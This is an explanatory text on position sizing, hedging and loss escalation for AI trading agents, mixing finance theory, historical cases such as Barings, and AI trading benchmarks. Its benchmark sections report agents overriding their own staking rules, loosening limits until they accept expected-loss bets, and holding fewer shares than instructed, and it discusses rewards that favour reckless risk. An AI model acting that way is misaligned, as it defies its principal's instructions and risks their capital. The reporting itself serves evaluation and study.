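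For a more cautious principal with the utility function u(w) = −1/w, the best stake on the 55% bet is 5%. It stays at 5% whether ten bets remain or ten thousand, so a long horizon gives him no reason to move to the full Kelly stake of 10%. It also takes many bets before full Kelly is very likely to be ahead of half Kelly. The probability is about 62% after 100 bets and about 79% after 1,000.

The usual reply is that the Kelly fraction still works as a ceiling. A larger position brings bigger swings and slower growth, so only a principal who would accept being poorer in most cases for a small chance of a fortune should want one. This seems right, and it is consistent with Samuelson's point, because how far below the ceiling to stay depends on the principal's attitude to risk.

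A loss limit can turn that attitude into a number. For many small bets at *c* times the Kelly fraction, the chance that the account ever falls to a fraction *x* of its starting value is approximately

x^(2/c − 1).

With full Kelly, the account has a 50% chance of halving at some point. The mandate for the 10,000-dollar account allowed a total loss of 1,500 dollars, so *x* is 0.85. The chance of reaching that limit is 85% with full Kelly, 61% with half Kelly and 32% with quarter Kelly. To get it below 5%, the agent has to stake about a tenth of the Kelly fraction, which gives up about four fifths of the growth. These figures assume that the agent has estimated its edge correctly.

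### Correlated positions

The same approximation works for shares. If μ is the expected return above what cash earns and σ is the volatility over the same period, the Kelly fraction is

f* = μ / σ².

A share with a daily volatility of 2% has an annual variance of about 0.10. If the agent expects the share to return 5% a year more than cash, the Kelly fraction is about 50%, which gives the $5,000 position in the example.

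Now suppose the agent finds five shares like this one. If it sizes each of them alone, it puts 50% of the capital into each and ends up with a leverage of 2.5. That is right only if the shares move independently. For *n* positions with the same expected return and volatility, where any two have correlation ρ, the right size for each is

f = μ / (σ² (1 + (n − 1)ρ)).

With a correlation of 0.6, each position should be about 15% of capital, or 73% in total. An agent that ignores the correlation holds 3.4 times the Kelly amount. Its capital then shrinks by about 9% a year relative to cash, even though it was right about all five shares. When positions differ, the general formula is f* = Σ⁻¹μ, where μ is now the list of expected returns and Σ is the matrix of variances and covariances. The agent has to estimate all of these, and the correlations can rise when prices fall.

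### Volatility targeting

The expected return is hard to estimate for the Kelly formula because returns are so noisy. For a share with an annual volatility of 32%, the standard error of the average annual return is more than 6 percentage points after 25 years of data, too large to reliably distinguish an edge of 5% a year from zero. Volatility is much easier to measure. One year of daily returns gives an estimate with a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points, as long as volatility doesn't change.

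*Volatility targeting* therefore sizes the position from volatility alone. The share of capital in the position is

w = σ_target / σ̂,

where σ̂ is the current estimate of the asset's volatility. With a target of 1% a day, the agent holds 5,000 dollars of a share whose daily volatility is 2%. As with the mandate's shortfall limit, the position halves when volatility doubles. If volatility falls to 0.5%, the formula asks for 20,000 dollars, and the mandate's ban on borrowing has to cap the position at 10,000.

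Many traders estimate volatility in a way that gives recent days more weight, for example

σ̂²(new) = 0.94 σ̂²(old) + 0.06 r²,

where *r* is the latest daily return. Suppose the share drops 6% in a day. The account falls to 9,700 dollars, with 4,700 of it in shares, and the volatility estimate rises from 2% to 2.43%. The new target is about 3,990 dollars, so the agent sells about 710 dollars of shares. It still took the 6% drop at the old size.

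Volatility targeting agrees with Kelly only when expected returns rise in proportion to volatility. If volatility doubles and the expected return stays at 5%, the Kelly position falls to a quarter of its size, while volatility targeting only halves it. Volatility targeting also gives a position with no edge the same size as an equally volatile one with a good edge. On the earlier trade that wins 97% of the time, it fails as maximum drawdown does, because the measured volatility is zero until the first loss and the formula therefore sets no limit on size.

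### KellyBench

An agent can know all of this and still not do it. KellyBench, published by General Reasoning in April 2026, tests language models on the whole task, from estimating probabilities to placing bets. Each run simulates the 120 matchdays of the 2023–24 English Premier League season. On each matchday, the agent sees the fixtures and the bookmakers' odds from just before kick-off. It can bet on a home win, a draw, an away win, or more or fewer than 2.5 goals, and then it learns the results. It has match records going back to 1993, detailed player statistics, and an offline computer for training statistical models. The reward is the change in log wealth, so an agent with the right probabilities does best by staking the Kelly fraction.

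The models had probably seen the season's results in training. Grady and colleagues told them to follow a rules-based strategy and threatened to eliminate any that didn't. In one run, GPT-5.4 noted that it knew Manchester City had beaten Burnley 3–0, but it still followed its statistical model. The researchers found no sign that models used remembered results to cheat, and the models' poor performance supports that finding.

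Five models ran five times each. The returns below cover the whole season, and the last column describes what the agents did, which often differed from what they had planned.

| Model | Average return | Best run | Worst run | Runs ruined | Staking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | −7.9% | +34.1% | −32.9% | 0 | Flat 4–8% of capital, penny bets in one run |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | −11.2% | +21.5% | −44.7% | 0 | 0.15 to 0.25 of Kelly |
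| GLM-5 (Z.ai) | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% | 1 | Flat 5%, quarter Kelly or full Kelly |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | −66.0% | +33.7% | −100% | 3 | Flat stakes, or 0.05 to 0.10 of Kelly |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot AI) | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% | 2 | Mostly improvised |

Only 3 of the 25 runs made a profit, and 6 lost everything. The main cause was that the agents had no edge. Grady and colleagues compared the probabilities behind the bets with those implied by the odds, using *log loss*, which is the average of −ln(probability given to what happened). All five models did worse than the market, by between 0.016 and 0.080. The measure has a direct link to growth. If an agent spreads its capital over the outcomes at fair odds, in proportion to its own probabilities *p*, its expected log growth is

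g = Σ p*(x) ln(p(x) / q(x)),

where p* are the true probabilities and *q* the market's. Capital grows only if the agent's probabilities are closer to the truth than the market's. A log loss 0.016 worse than the market's corresponds to shrinking by roughly 1.6% a bet, before the bookmaker's margin.

With so little to gain, the agents should have staked almost nothing. Poor sizing turned a modest disadvantage into ruin. In 9 of the 25 runs the agent placed its bets without a principled rule for sizing them, and in 7 it wrote code for the Kelly formula but never called it. In one run Kimi K2.5 wrote a correct quarter-Kelly function but kept formatting its commands incorrectly. One garbled command then staked 98% of its money on a match between Burnley and Luton, about £114,000 when starting capital is scaled to £100,000. In another run it overrode its own Kelly calculation and staked everything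 on the last bet. Gemini placed thirteen bets at once in one run, totalling 38% of its capital, and in another it loosened its rules until it accepted bets that it expected to lose.

Even correct Kelly code can't protect an agent from bad probabilities, but staking a fraction of the Kelly amount reduces the damage. On the first matchday of one run, the statistical model that Opus 4.6 had trained gave Burnley, a newly promoted team, a 40.1% chance of beating Manchester City, the champions. The odds implied 12.5%. Full Kelly would have staked 31.5% of the capital on Burnley. Opus staked a quarter of that, £17 of its £220 capital (unscaled). It also bet £6 on a draw and £5 on fewer than 2.5 goals, and all three bets lost when City won 3–0. If the odds were right after removing the bookmaker's margin, the Burnley bet would reduce expected log growth by about 0.20 at full Kelly and about 0.02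 at quarter Kelly.

That run then went better than most. Opus worked out that its model had no edge, rebuilt it to lean towards the bookmakers' odds, and recovered from £135 to £219. Another Opus run cut its stakes from 0.25 to 0.15 of Kelly after a series of drawdowns, responding more to the losses than to a new estimate of its edge. The clearest case is a GPT-5.4 run that made about 160 tool calls before its first bet. It found that its log loss was 0.974, slightly worse than the market's 0.971, and bet a penny at a time on 60% of the matchdays. Such small stakes ruled out a large profit, but they were close to what the Kelly formula recommends without an edge.

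Runs that kept retraining their models and revising their strategy lost 11.1% on average, compared with 70% for runs that never changed anything. The stronger models adapted more often, so adapting may not explain the difference. Grady and colleagues also gave Opus 4.6 a 52-point list of good practice that experts from betting funds helped write, including fractional Kelly and special treatment of promoted teams. It then lost an average of 0.7% over three runs. Part of the problem may therefore be that the models don't apply knowledge they already have unless someone spells it out, though the list covered much more than sizing.

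Human results suggest a small profit was possible. A person with two years' experience with football models made 5.1% with only 39 bets, after testing about 260 variables and keeping fewer than 10. But the strategy had a 38% chance of losing money by that person's own probabilities. A well-known statistical method from 1997 lost 15.4%. It did better than three of the models and worse than GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, although the paper claims in one place that the method beat every model.

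The ranking of the models is not very reliable. All the runs use the same season, so an unusual set of results affects every one of them. In the first version, Opus 4.6 averaged −11% over three runs and GPT-5.4 averaged −13.6%, according to the Korean newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun's *첨단 AI 모델들이 프리미어리그 경기에 베팅했더니···“모두 손실”*. After two more runs per model, GPT-5.4 was ahead. Many more runs would be expensive, since one with a model like GPT-5.4 costs about $2,000. The models date from early 2026, and newer ones may do better.

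The bookmaker's margin of about 5.3% made the task harder. At that margin, a winning bet on a fair coin toss pays only about 90 pence of profit per pound staked. An agent needs to win 52.6% of such bets to break even, and the Kelly stake for a 55% chance falls from 10% to 5% of the bankroll. The rules also required at least one bet on every matchday, but a one-penny bet was enough, so the requirement doesn't explain why six runs lost everything.

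### A constant cash share

An agent managing a stock portfolio faces a milder form of the same question when it decides how much of the capital to invest and how much to keep in cash. *Inside the Trading Loop* (Jia, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a language model makes this decision better than a fixed rule. The system picks about ten US stocks whose prices have risen most over the past one to three months. Two analysts, both running on Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5, read company news and economic indicators. Ordinary software then turns their reports into a portfolio.

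Jia and colleagues replayed 119 trading days from March to August 2026 with different degrees of authority for the model. In one version, the analysts' scores fed into the stock weights and into a formula that set the cash share. In another, the economic analyst's recommendation set the cash share directly. That version had the highest return of the three main ones, but the analyst recommended almost the same thing every day, to add to the positions, which left 5% in cash. When the researchers fixed the cash share at 5% and made no model calls, the return was close to that of the model's own sizing.

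The simplest explanation is that the portfolio gained from being almost fully invested while its stocks rose. The comparison doesn't rule out a benefit from the model's judgment, because the fixed version also used different inputs for the stock weights, and the confidence intervals for every version's advantage over the baseline include zero. The researchers chose 5% because the model had picked it most often, so a principal couldn't have known in March to use it. Still, anyone who pays for a model to set the exposure should first check that it does better than a fixed one.

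The simulated returns of 55.5% to 58.7% are a poor guide to what an agent would earn. Over the dates both covered, the main replay returned 25.8 percentage points more than the system's practice account, partly because some of the account's orders never filled. The practice account gained 34.5% between March 11 and August 28, while an S&P 500 index fund gained 14.4%, but the account ran on fixed rules without a language model. The account's maximum drawdown was 26.8%, compared with 6.3% for the fund, and it earned less per unit of volatility than the fund did. The system had no volatility target, and a principal with the 15% loss limit from the earlier mandate would have had to watch the account closely through the summer.

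## When should the agent hedge?

The simplest way to make a position less risky is to sell part of it. The agent can also keep the whole position and offset its risk with a second one, called a *hedge*. It might sell short something that tends to move with the position, sell a *future* (a contract for a later sale at a price agreed today), or buy an option that pays out if the price falls. Hedges usually cost money and can fail in ways that selling can't, so the agent needs a reason to hedge rather than sell.

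Suppose the principal's account holds $5,000 of a technology fund with an annual volatility of 20%. To protect against a general fall in share prices, the agent can sell short an index fund that covers the whole market and has a volatility of 16%. The two funds' returns have a correlation of 0.9.

### The minimum-variance hedge ratio

Let σₛ be the volatility of the position, σ_f the volatility of the hedge and ρ their correlation. If the agent sells short *h* dollars of the index fund for every dollar in the technology fund, the variance of the combined return is

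σₛ² − 2hρσₛσ_f + h²σ_f².

The middle term is the benefit of the hedge, and the last is the risk that the hedge adds. The variance is smallest where its derivative with respect to *h* is zero:

−2ρσₛσ_f + 2hσ_f² = 0,

which gives the *minimum-variance hedge ratio*

h* = ρσₛ / σ_f.

In the example this is 0.9 × 20 / 16 = 1.125, so the agent sells short $5,625 of the index fund. The remaining volatility is σₛ√(1 − ρ²), or about 8.7%, which is more than two fifths of the original volatility even with a correlation of 0.9.

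Now suppose the correlation drops to 0.6 and the agent leaves the hedge alone. The volatility is then

√(20² − 2 × 1.125 × 0.6 × 20 × 16 + 1.125² × 16²) ≈ 17.1%.

The principal is paying for a hedge that removes very little risk. The hedge and the position can stop moving together, which is called *basis risk*. A hedge adds risk when it is more than twice the size that minimizes variance, which happens here if their correlation falls below 0.45. If the agent mistakenly buys the index fund instead of selling it, volatility rises to 37%.

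### When holding less is better

The agent could also bring the volatility down to 8.7% by selling 56% of the technology fund. That works whatever happens to the correlation.

The agent could insure the position by buying a *put option*, the right to sell at a fixed price. A three-month put that starts to pay after a 5% fall would cost about 94 dollars for this position, according to the standard Black–Scholes formula with 20% volatility and no interest. The table shows the principal's gain or loss in dollars after three months, before other costs.

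| Return of the technology fund | −30% | −5% | 0% | +10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | −1,500 | −250 | 0 | +500 |
| Sell 56% | −654 | −109 | 0 | +218 |
| Short 5,625 dollars of the index fund (average result) | −285 | −48 | 0 | +95 |
| Buy the put | −344 | −344 | −94 | +406 |

The short position looks good in a crash, but the figures in its row depend on the correlation staying at 0.9. Even then, the results vary by about 200 dollars around these averages. If the technology fund fell 30% while the index did not move, the principal would lose the full 1,500 dollars.

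Selling also tends to give a higher expected return than hedging. Suppose the agent expects the technology fund to earn 5% a year more than cash and the index fund 4% more. If it sells 56% of the technology fund, the principal can still expect to earn 2.2% more than cash on the original 5,000 dollars. With the short position, he can expect 5 − 1.125 × 4 = 0.5% more, for the same volatility and before the fee for borrowing the shares. The hedge has the higher expected return only if the agent expects the index to return less than about 2.5% above cash. It suits an agent that has an edge in picking technology shares over the market and wants to keep that bet while removing the market risk.

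A hedge also makes sense when the principal can't easily sell, either because the sale may trigger a large tax bill or because the exposure is, for example, a payment in euros that arrives in three months. The put caps the loss even if the price falls sharply overnight, which neither a smaller position nor a short sale does. But renewing it every quarter costs about 380 dollars in a year when it never pays out, more than the 250 dollars that the fund is expected to earn above cash. For an ordinary account of liquid shares, holding less should be the default, so the principal loses little under the example mandate, which bans short sales and options.

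### Metallgesellschaft and funding risk

A hedger can run out of cash before the position being hedged pays anything. This *funding risk* brought the German industrial group Metallgesellschaft close to bankruptcy in 1993. Its American oil subsidiary had promised customers about 160 million barrels of gasoline and heating oil at fixed prices for up to ten years. The subsidiary bought futures and swaps (private contracts that also pay according to the price) to protect itself against a rise in the oil price. PE Media Network's *Oil trading's biggest bust* puts the futures at 55 million barrels and the swaps at 110 million, all due within four months. The company planned to replace them as they expired.

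The price of oil then fell by about 25%. The promises to customers became more profitable, but that profit would arrive over years, while the exchange settled the futures in cash every day. Each one-dollar fall in the price of a barrel cost the company 55 million dollars on the futures alone, and the customers owed no matching payments (PE Media Network). Replacing the expiring contracts also cost money, according to a McGraw Hill textbook case. The board eventually fired the chief executive and ordered the hedging to stop. The company closed most of the delivery programme in January 1994 (Mann, 1997, *Öltermingeschäfte und die Krise der Metallgesellschaft in den Jahren 1993–1995*).

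Economists still disagree about whether the hedge was sound. The Spanish derivatives exchange MEFF (2023), which puts the loss at 1.3 billion dollars, reports that Christopher Culp and Merton Miller considered the position a prudent hedge that ran into a cash problem, while Antonio Mello and John Parsons considered it highly speculative. According to Wahrenburg's *Hedging Oil Price Risk*, critics thought one barrel of short-term contracts for each barrel promised was far too much.

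The minimum-variance hedge ratio supports the critics' view that the hedge was too large. The price of oil for delivery next month usually moves more than the price for delivery in five years, and the two are not perfectly correlated. Both facts push the ratio below one. A smaller hedge would also have needed less cash. Even if Culp and Miller were right about the programme's eventual value, the company had to be able to keep paying until it realised that value.

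An agent with the short index position faces the same problem on a small scale. If the index rises, the short position loses money at once, and gains on the technology fund help only if the broker accepts them as collateral. A two-standard-deviation rise over three months is 16%, which would cost 900 dollars. The agent should set aside at least that much cash, on top of the broker's required deposit, before it opens the hedge.

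### The London Whale

In 2012, JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on a portfolio it had described as a hedge (U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades*, 2013). The portfolio held credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely borrowers are to default. It was supposed to gain when credit conditions worsened and the bank's loans lost value.

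In early 2012, JPMorgan wanted to reduce the risk of a credit portfolio meant to offset losses on its loans. Instead of closing positions, its London traders, including one nicknamed the London Whale, added very large ones in the opposite direction, until the portfolio as a whole stood to lose money if credit worsened. The bank's loans would lose money in the same conditions, so the hedge now added to the risk it was meant to offset.

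Each of these trades could pass as an adjustment to a hedge, so calling them hedges gave no protection. The Senate subcommittee recommended that regulators require banks to identify their internal portfolios with large derivative holdings and test their hedging practices periodically. An AI agent could make the same mistake more easily. If its history describes a short position as "index hedge", the agent may keep treating the position as protection long after selling the technology fund.

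### Learned hedging policies

Most research on AI and hedging studies neural networks trained only to hedge, not language models. They learn by *reinforcement learning*, in which software tries many actions and shifts towards those that earn more reward. The usual task is to hedge an option on the S&P 500 index. The benchmark is the option's *delta*, which is how much its price changes when the index moves by one point. If a call option (the right to buy) has a delta of 0.5, its owner can offset small moves by selling short half a unit of the index. The Black–Scholes formula for delta assumes constant volatility and free, continuous trading, so there is room for improvement.

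In *What Does Deep Hedging Actually Learn?*, Zernikov (2026) trained networks on past option prices and tested them on later years, from 2015 to 2023. The reward penalised daily losses but did not count gains. In every test year, the networks sold less of the index on average than the formula prescribed, because expected volatility usually rises when the index falls, which raises option prices and reduces the loss on the call. The variance of bad outcomes was significantly lower than with the formula in seven of the nine years.

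In 2022, the index fell about 20%, and on falling days the rise in expected volatility offset only 7.9% of the call's loss from the index move. When the index and the call fell together, the network's short position recovered 92% of the loss on the call, while the formula's recovered about 101%. This is a less visible form of basis risk, because the network had learned a relationship between prices that then weakened. Zernikov also left out trading costs.

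In *Delta-Vega Hedging with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Colombi, Di Francesco and Rossi (2026) included costs and let the network trade a second option as well as the index. They trained it on 360,000 simulated price paths and applied it unchanged to real prices from 2019 to 2022. All figures are percentages of the index's starting value.

| Hedge | Standard deviation of result | Expected shortfall at the 95% level |
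|---|---|---|
| Formula, index only | 1.17 | 4.78 |
| Formula, index and second option | 0.56 | 1.84 |
| Learned policy, index and second option | 0.48 | 0.97 |

The learned policy's advantage came mostly from the pandemic year of 2020. In 2021 and 2022, its results varied more than those of the formula with the same two instruments, and in 2022 the index-only hedge's results varied least. The 1,193 test cases come from only 15 separate periods of 60 trading days, so one crash can strongly affect the overall result.

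Protection also became more expensive to trade in the crash. Colombi and colleagues assumed that trading the second option costs 1% of its price, but half the gap between buying and selling prices averaged 1.94% in 2020, up from 0.56% the year before. Charging the higher rate would lower the average result by roughly another 0.06 percentage points, which wouldn't overturn the finding for 2020. If an agent waits until a crash has started to buy insurance, the price of the option will probably have risen too.

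Learned policies can also save money by trading less. *Deep Hedging with Options Using the Implied Volatility Surface* (2025) reports that its networks learned no-trade regions, ranges in which they leave a slightly wrong hedge alone. The networks achieved lower risk than the benchmarks at similar or lower cost.

### How language models hedge

There is much less evidence on language models. *LiveOption* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how well eight of them protected shareholdings with put options in a simulation of 2025. Each model hedged five holdings, including Nvidia and Tesla. All eight earned less than the same shares without a hedge, by 3 to 14 percentage points. Seven reduced the maximum drawdown by 1.5 to 9 points, and one made it slightly worse. On average, hedging lowered the return by 7.9 points and the maximum drawdown by 4.2 points.

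Insurance normally costs money when no disaster follows, so a lower return doesn't prove that the models hedged badly. Their puts paid off when prices fell in February and March, but the models then lost the gains by continuing to renew the puts after the market had settled. A program that bought puts by a fixed rule had about the same return as the models' average and reduced drawdown roughly twice as much, which is stronger evidence that the models hedged badly.

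A smaller position can easily be mistaken for a good hedge. Llama 3.3 70B cut the drawdown by 6.9 points, the third-best result, but it owned fewer shares than instructed for long stretches in four of the five holdings, including on 246 of 250 trading days for Tesla. Some of that reduction probably came from owning fewer shares.

Coding a hedge correctly is a separate skill. In *Market-Bench*, Srivastava, Jung and Mateega (2025) asked thirteen models to program a simulation that hedges an options portfolio with Microsoft shares, and compared the output with a reference version. Two models never produced a program that ran, and three others had larger average errors than a baseline that repeated the starting values. The best model, GPT-5.2, had about a sixteenth of the baseline's error. The faults listed include misreading the sign of delta, which makes the hedge add to the exposure. These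 models date from 2025, and current ones may well do better. Neither benchmark tests whether a model would recognise when to sell part of a position instead of hedging it.

### Rules for placing and closing a hedge

Before hedging, the agent should add up the principal's exposures across all holdings and commitments. Suppose a firm expects 100,000 euros from a customer in three months and owes a supplier 60,000 euros on the same day. Its net exposure is 40,000 euros. An agent that looks only at the customer's invoice would sell 100,000 euros forward and leave the firm with a 60,000-euro bet against the euro. A broker's tools may show the agent every account at that broker, but they won't show a mortgage, a pension elsewhere or a salary paid in the employer's shares, so the agent has to ask the principal about these.

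Agents need access to their current portfolio throughout trading. Luo and colleagues had three models trade options that expired the same day. When the researchers removed the current portfolio from the models' input, the average maximum drawdown rose from 4.4% to 12.4%.

The agent should then record which exposure the hedge offsets, how large that exposure is, what correlation it assumes and when the hedge should end. If it can't name the exposure, the trade is a new position and has to meet the mandate's ordinary limits. The record also shows when a hedge is the wrong size. A standard US option contract covers 100 shares, so if an agent buys one put to hedge 50 shares, it has insured twice what the principal owns, and half of the put is a bet that the price will fall.

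The agent can test the hedge on recent returns by comparing the volatility of the hedged position with the volatility of the position alone. This gives only a rough estimate. With 60 days of data, a measured correlation of 0.9 is compatible with a true value between about 0.84 and 0.94, so the volatility of the hedged technology fund could be anywhere from 7% to 11%. The agent should repeat the test on data from past crashes and while the hedge is in place, and treat a falling correlation as a reason to reduce both positions. It doesn't need to correct every small deviation from the ideal ratio, since each correction costs money.

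Finally, the agent should close both sides together. Zernikov reports that with the Black–Scholes hedge in 2023, the options had a variance of 5.71 and the short index positions 5.25, but the two together had a variance of only 0.05 because their gains and losses almost cancelled. An agent that sold the option and forgot the short position would have been left with about a hundred times the variance of the pair. The same thing can happen if the agent places both closing orders and only one fills, so it should check both before it ends its turn. If one didn't fill, it should close the remaining side or restore the hedge.

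## Why do losses escalate?

Forgetting one half of a hedge increases risk by accident. Risk can also grow when a trader responds to a loss with a larger bet. If that bet also loses, the loss is bigger than the last, and a few such losses in a row can empty an account that would have survived more than a hundred small ones.

### Doubling after every loss

Suppose an agent with 1,270 dollars bets on a fair coin. It stakes 10 dollars, doubles the stake after each loss and goes back to 10 dollars after a win. If it loses 10, 20 and 40 dollars and then wins 80, it is 10 dollars ahead. A win always recovers everything lost since the previous win, plus 10 dollars. Seven losses in a row would use up all the agent's money.

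| Losses in a row so far | Capital left | Next stake | Stake as a share of capital left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,270 | 10 | 0.8% |
| 2 | 1,240 | 40 | 3.2% |
| 4 | 1,120 | 160 | 14% |
| 5 | 960 | 320 | 33% |
| 6 | 640 | 640 | 100% |

Call each series of bets that ends in a win or in ruin a cycle. Seven straight losses have a probability of 1/128, so the expected gain from a cycle is

(127/128) × 10 − (1/128) × 1,270 = 0.

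If the agent pays its winnings out to the principal, every cycle starts with the same 1,270 dollars. The chance of seven straight losses within 100 cycles is then 1 − (127/128)¹⁰⁰, or about 54%.

In the other 46% of cases, the principal has gained 1,000 dollars on capital of 1,270 dollars and has never seen a losing cycle. As with the earlier trade that wins 97% of the time, measured volatility and value at risk don't reveal the danger before the first loss.

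Such a record is very weak evidence of skill, though it looks like skill until the loss arrives, as Brown and Steenbeek point out in *Doubling*, their study of the trader Nick Leeson. Suppose the principal initially thinks the agent is equally likely to be doubling or to have found a risk-free profit. A hundred wins in a row should raise his confidence in the risk-free profit only from 50% to 69%.

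He would learn more from the balance after every toss. Among the accounts that survive 100 cycles, about nine in ten were down at least 310 dollars at some point. The equivalent mistake in a trading account is to look only at closed trades. If an agent closes its winners, keeps adding to its losers and reports only the profit on closed trades, its record will look like the doubler's, even if it isn't trying to hide anything.

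More capital makes the failure rarer but larger. With 20,470 dollars, the agent can survive ten straight losses and fails in only one cycle in 2,048, but then it loses everything. Doubling is unsafe even with a real edge. If the agent starts with 1,270 dollars and wins 55% of its bets, it earns about 5.20 dollars per cycle on average but has a 31% chance of ruin within 100 cycles. After six straight losses, it stakes all of its remaining 640 dollars, while the Kelly stake would be 64 dollars.

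### Trying to get back to even

Few traders set out to follow a doubling system. They can drift into one because a loss changes how the next bet looks to them. In *prospect theory*, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a *reference point*, often the amount they started with. With the two authors' estimates from 1992, the value of a gain or loss of *x* dollars is

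v(x) = x^0.88 for gains, and v(x) = −2.25 (−x)^0.88 for losses.

The factor 2.25 means a loss hurts more than twice as much as an equal gain pleases. Because the exponent is below 1, each further dollar of loss hurts less than the one before, so someone who has already lost a lot has relatively little to fear from losing more.

Take a trader who is 1,000 dollars down and can toss a coin that either wins the money back or doubles the loss. If her reference point is still the old balance, accepting the loss has a value of −982 and the toss has a value of −904, so she tosses. She would do so even if the chance of recovery were only 46%, when the toss loses another 80 dollars on average. If she had accepted the loss and taken the current balance as her reference point, the same fair toss would be worth −273, compared with zero for walking away, and she would refuse. (The full theory also gives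 probabilities unequal weights, which these figures leave out.)

The theory explains loss-chasing by a reference point that hasn't moved, but people don't always take more risk after a loss. The economists Richard Thaler and Eric Johnson tested this in 1990 with a variety of gambles. According to the summary of their results in *The effects of surrounding positive and negative experiences on risk taking*, people mostly became more cautious after a loss, except when a bet offered a chance to win back the whole loss. Thaler and Johnson called this exception the *break-even effect*. After a gain, people took more risk, as if they were playing with the casino's money, which is known as the *house-money effect*.

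Later evidence is mixed. *How Do Prior Gains and Losses Affect Subsequent Risk Taking?*, a study of individual horse-race bettors, found riskier bets after gains and safer ones after losses. The bettors preferred to break even, but that didn't necessarily lead them to make riskier bets. *Windfall Gains and House Money* separated house money, which people win by gambling, from windfalls, which they simply receive, such as a fee for taking part in an experiment. Windfalls consistently made people take more risk, while the house-money effect was much less common.

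The break-even effect is still the most worrying of these for a trading account, because leverage and options nearly always allow a bet large enough to recover the loss, just as a gambler who doubles the stake after each loss can always recover in one toss.

### Defending an earlier decision

People may also put more into a failing project because they chose it. Staw (1976), in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, had 240 business students play a financial executive at a company with falling profits. Some chose which of two divisions would receive $10 million for research, while others learned that someone else had already chosen. All the students then saw how both divisions had done over the next five years. For some, the chosen division had recovered, and for others it had continued to decline. They then divided another $20 million between the two divisions.

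The students gave the division the most money when they had chosen it themselves and it had then failed. The first 10 million dollars was gone no matter who had spent it, so it should not have affected the second decision. Staw called this pattern *escalation of commitment*. One common explanation is that people invest more to justify their earlier decision.

The finding has not replicated well. *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers, 2021) repeated the experiment with 365 Polish speakers. Participants gave more money to the division that was doing better, and who had made the first choice had no measurable effect. A preregistered repeat, *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), found partial support for the original result.

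Białek and colleagues also didn't ask their Polish participants to justify their first choice in writing, which Staw's students had to do. If writing a justification helps commit people to a decision, that could explain some of the difference in results. It would also matter for AI agents, whose history usually includes their own written reasons for each trade. In *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025) gave the task to a language model, which mostly moved money away from the failing division when it decided alone.

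### Gains for one person, losses for another

Even without any bias, escalation can be the best choice for someone who shares in the gains but not the losses. Suppose a trader receives 20% of any profit on a client's account. A fair coin toss for 1,000 dollars is worth 100 dollars to her on average, and a toss for 5,000 dollars is worth 500. The tosses themselves make no money on average, so the client pays for her average gain.

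A loss strengthens her incentive to take risks. If her bonus depends on the profit for the whole year and she is down 3,000 dollars in December, a safe profit of 1,000 dollars earns her nothing. A coin toss for 5,000 dollars gives her an even chance of ending the year up 2,000 dollars, with a bonus of 400. If she loses another 5,000, she is no worse off unless the client fires her.

Contests that rank people only by final return also encourage risk-taking. Suppose nine contestants hold cautious portfolios that will end within 5% of where they started. The tenth has about a 10% chance of winning if she invests as they do, but a 50% chance if she stakes everything on a coin toss. Anyone who hires the winner has therefore probably selected for risk-taking rather than skill.

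An AI agent receives no bonus, but its instructions can create the same problem. Suppose the principal's account has fallen to 9,000 dollars and the agent is told to get it back to 10,000. The only bet it can make pays even money and wins 49% of the time. An agent that bets 100 dollars at a time until it reaches the target or runs out of money succeeds in 66% of cases. One that tries to reach the target in a single bet, staking 1,000 dollars, then 2,000 after a loss, then 4,000 after another, succeeds in 89%. The mathematicians Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage proved in 1965 that no strategy has a better chance than this one when the odds are against the player.

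So an agent that doubles here has followed its instructions. The principal would have done better not to bet, because doubling loses 75 dollars on average and leaves him with nothing 11% of the time. A prompt that mentions only profit and sets no target is less extreme, but it gives the agent no reason to prefer a safe trade to a risky one with the same expected profit.

The reward in training can cause the same behaviour. Even a reward equal to profit, with losses subtracted in full, favours risk neutrality, which leads an agent to stake everything on any bet with an edge. The reward becomes one-sided if it can't fall below zero while the account can, or if it only records whether the agent made money. A developer who runs an agent many times and trains it further on the most profitable runs may also select the runs that took the most risk and got lucky. Of a thousand doublers, about 456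 would have a perfect record after 100 cycles. A reward such as KellyBench's change in log wealth discourages this risk-taking, because it falls without limit as the capital approaches zero.

### Barings

Barings, a London bank over 230 years old, collapsed in February 1995 after Leeson's losses in Singapore. The Board of Banking Supervision published the findings of the Bank of England's inquiry that July in its *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank* (1995). The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995) summarises them.

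Leeson had permission to profit from small price differences between the Singapore and Osaka exchanges by buying futures on one and selling them on the other. This carries little risk because the two sides offset each other. He also made large one-way bets without permission, mainly that Japan's Nikkei share index would rise. He ran both the trading and the office that recorded the trades. In July 1992, two days after Barings joined the Singapore exchange, he opened account 88888. It was nominally for correcting small errors, but within days he had staff change the software to leave it out of the market activity reports.

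Doubling usually works, and it worked for Leeson for more than a year. Brown and Steenbeek note that he recovered all his losses until October 1993. They quote his memoir, which describes how he kept increasing his position in July 1993 until a rising market turned a loss of 6 million pounds into a profit. He wrote that he had done it "simply by holding my nerve".

He also adjusted the prices of trades between accounts, so that profits appeared in the accounts his managers saw and losses went into account 88888. In 1994, the group that included his business reported five times its planned profit. His boss in London called him a "turbo arbitrageur". Barings' draft accounts for the year showed a pre-tax profit of £102 million. The hidden losses grew as follows.

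| Date | Cumulative hidden loss |
|---|---|
| End of 1993 | over £20 million |
| End of 1994 | over £200 million |
| 27 February 1995 | £827 million |
| After closing all positions | £927 million |

The figure for 1993 comes from the Chancellor's statement to Parliament in Hansard (1995), and the others from the Reserve Bank of Australia. At the end of 1994, Barings had about £350 million of capital and might have survived if someone had discovered the losses then.

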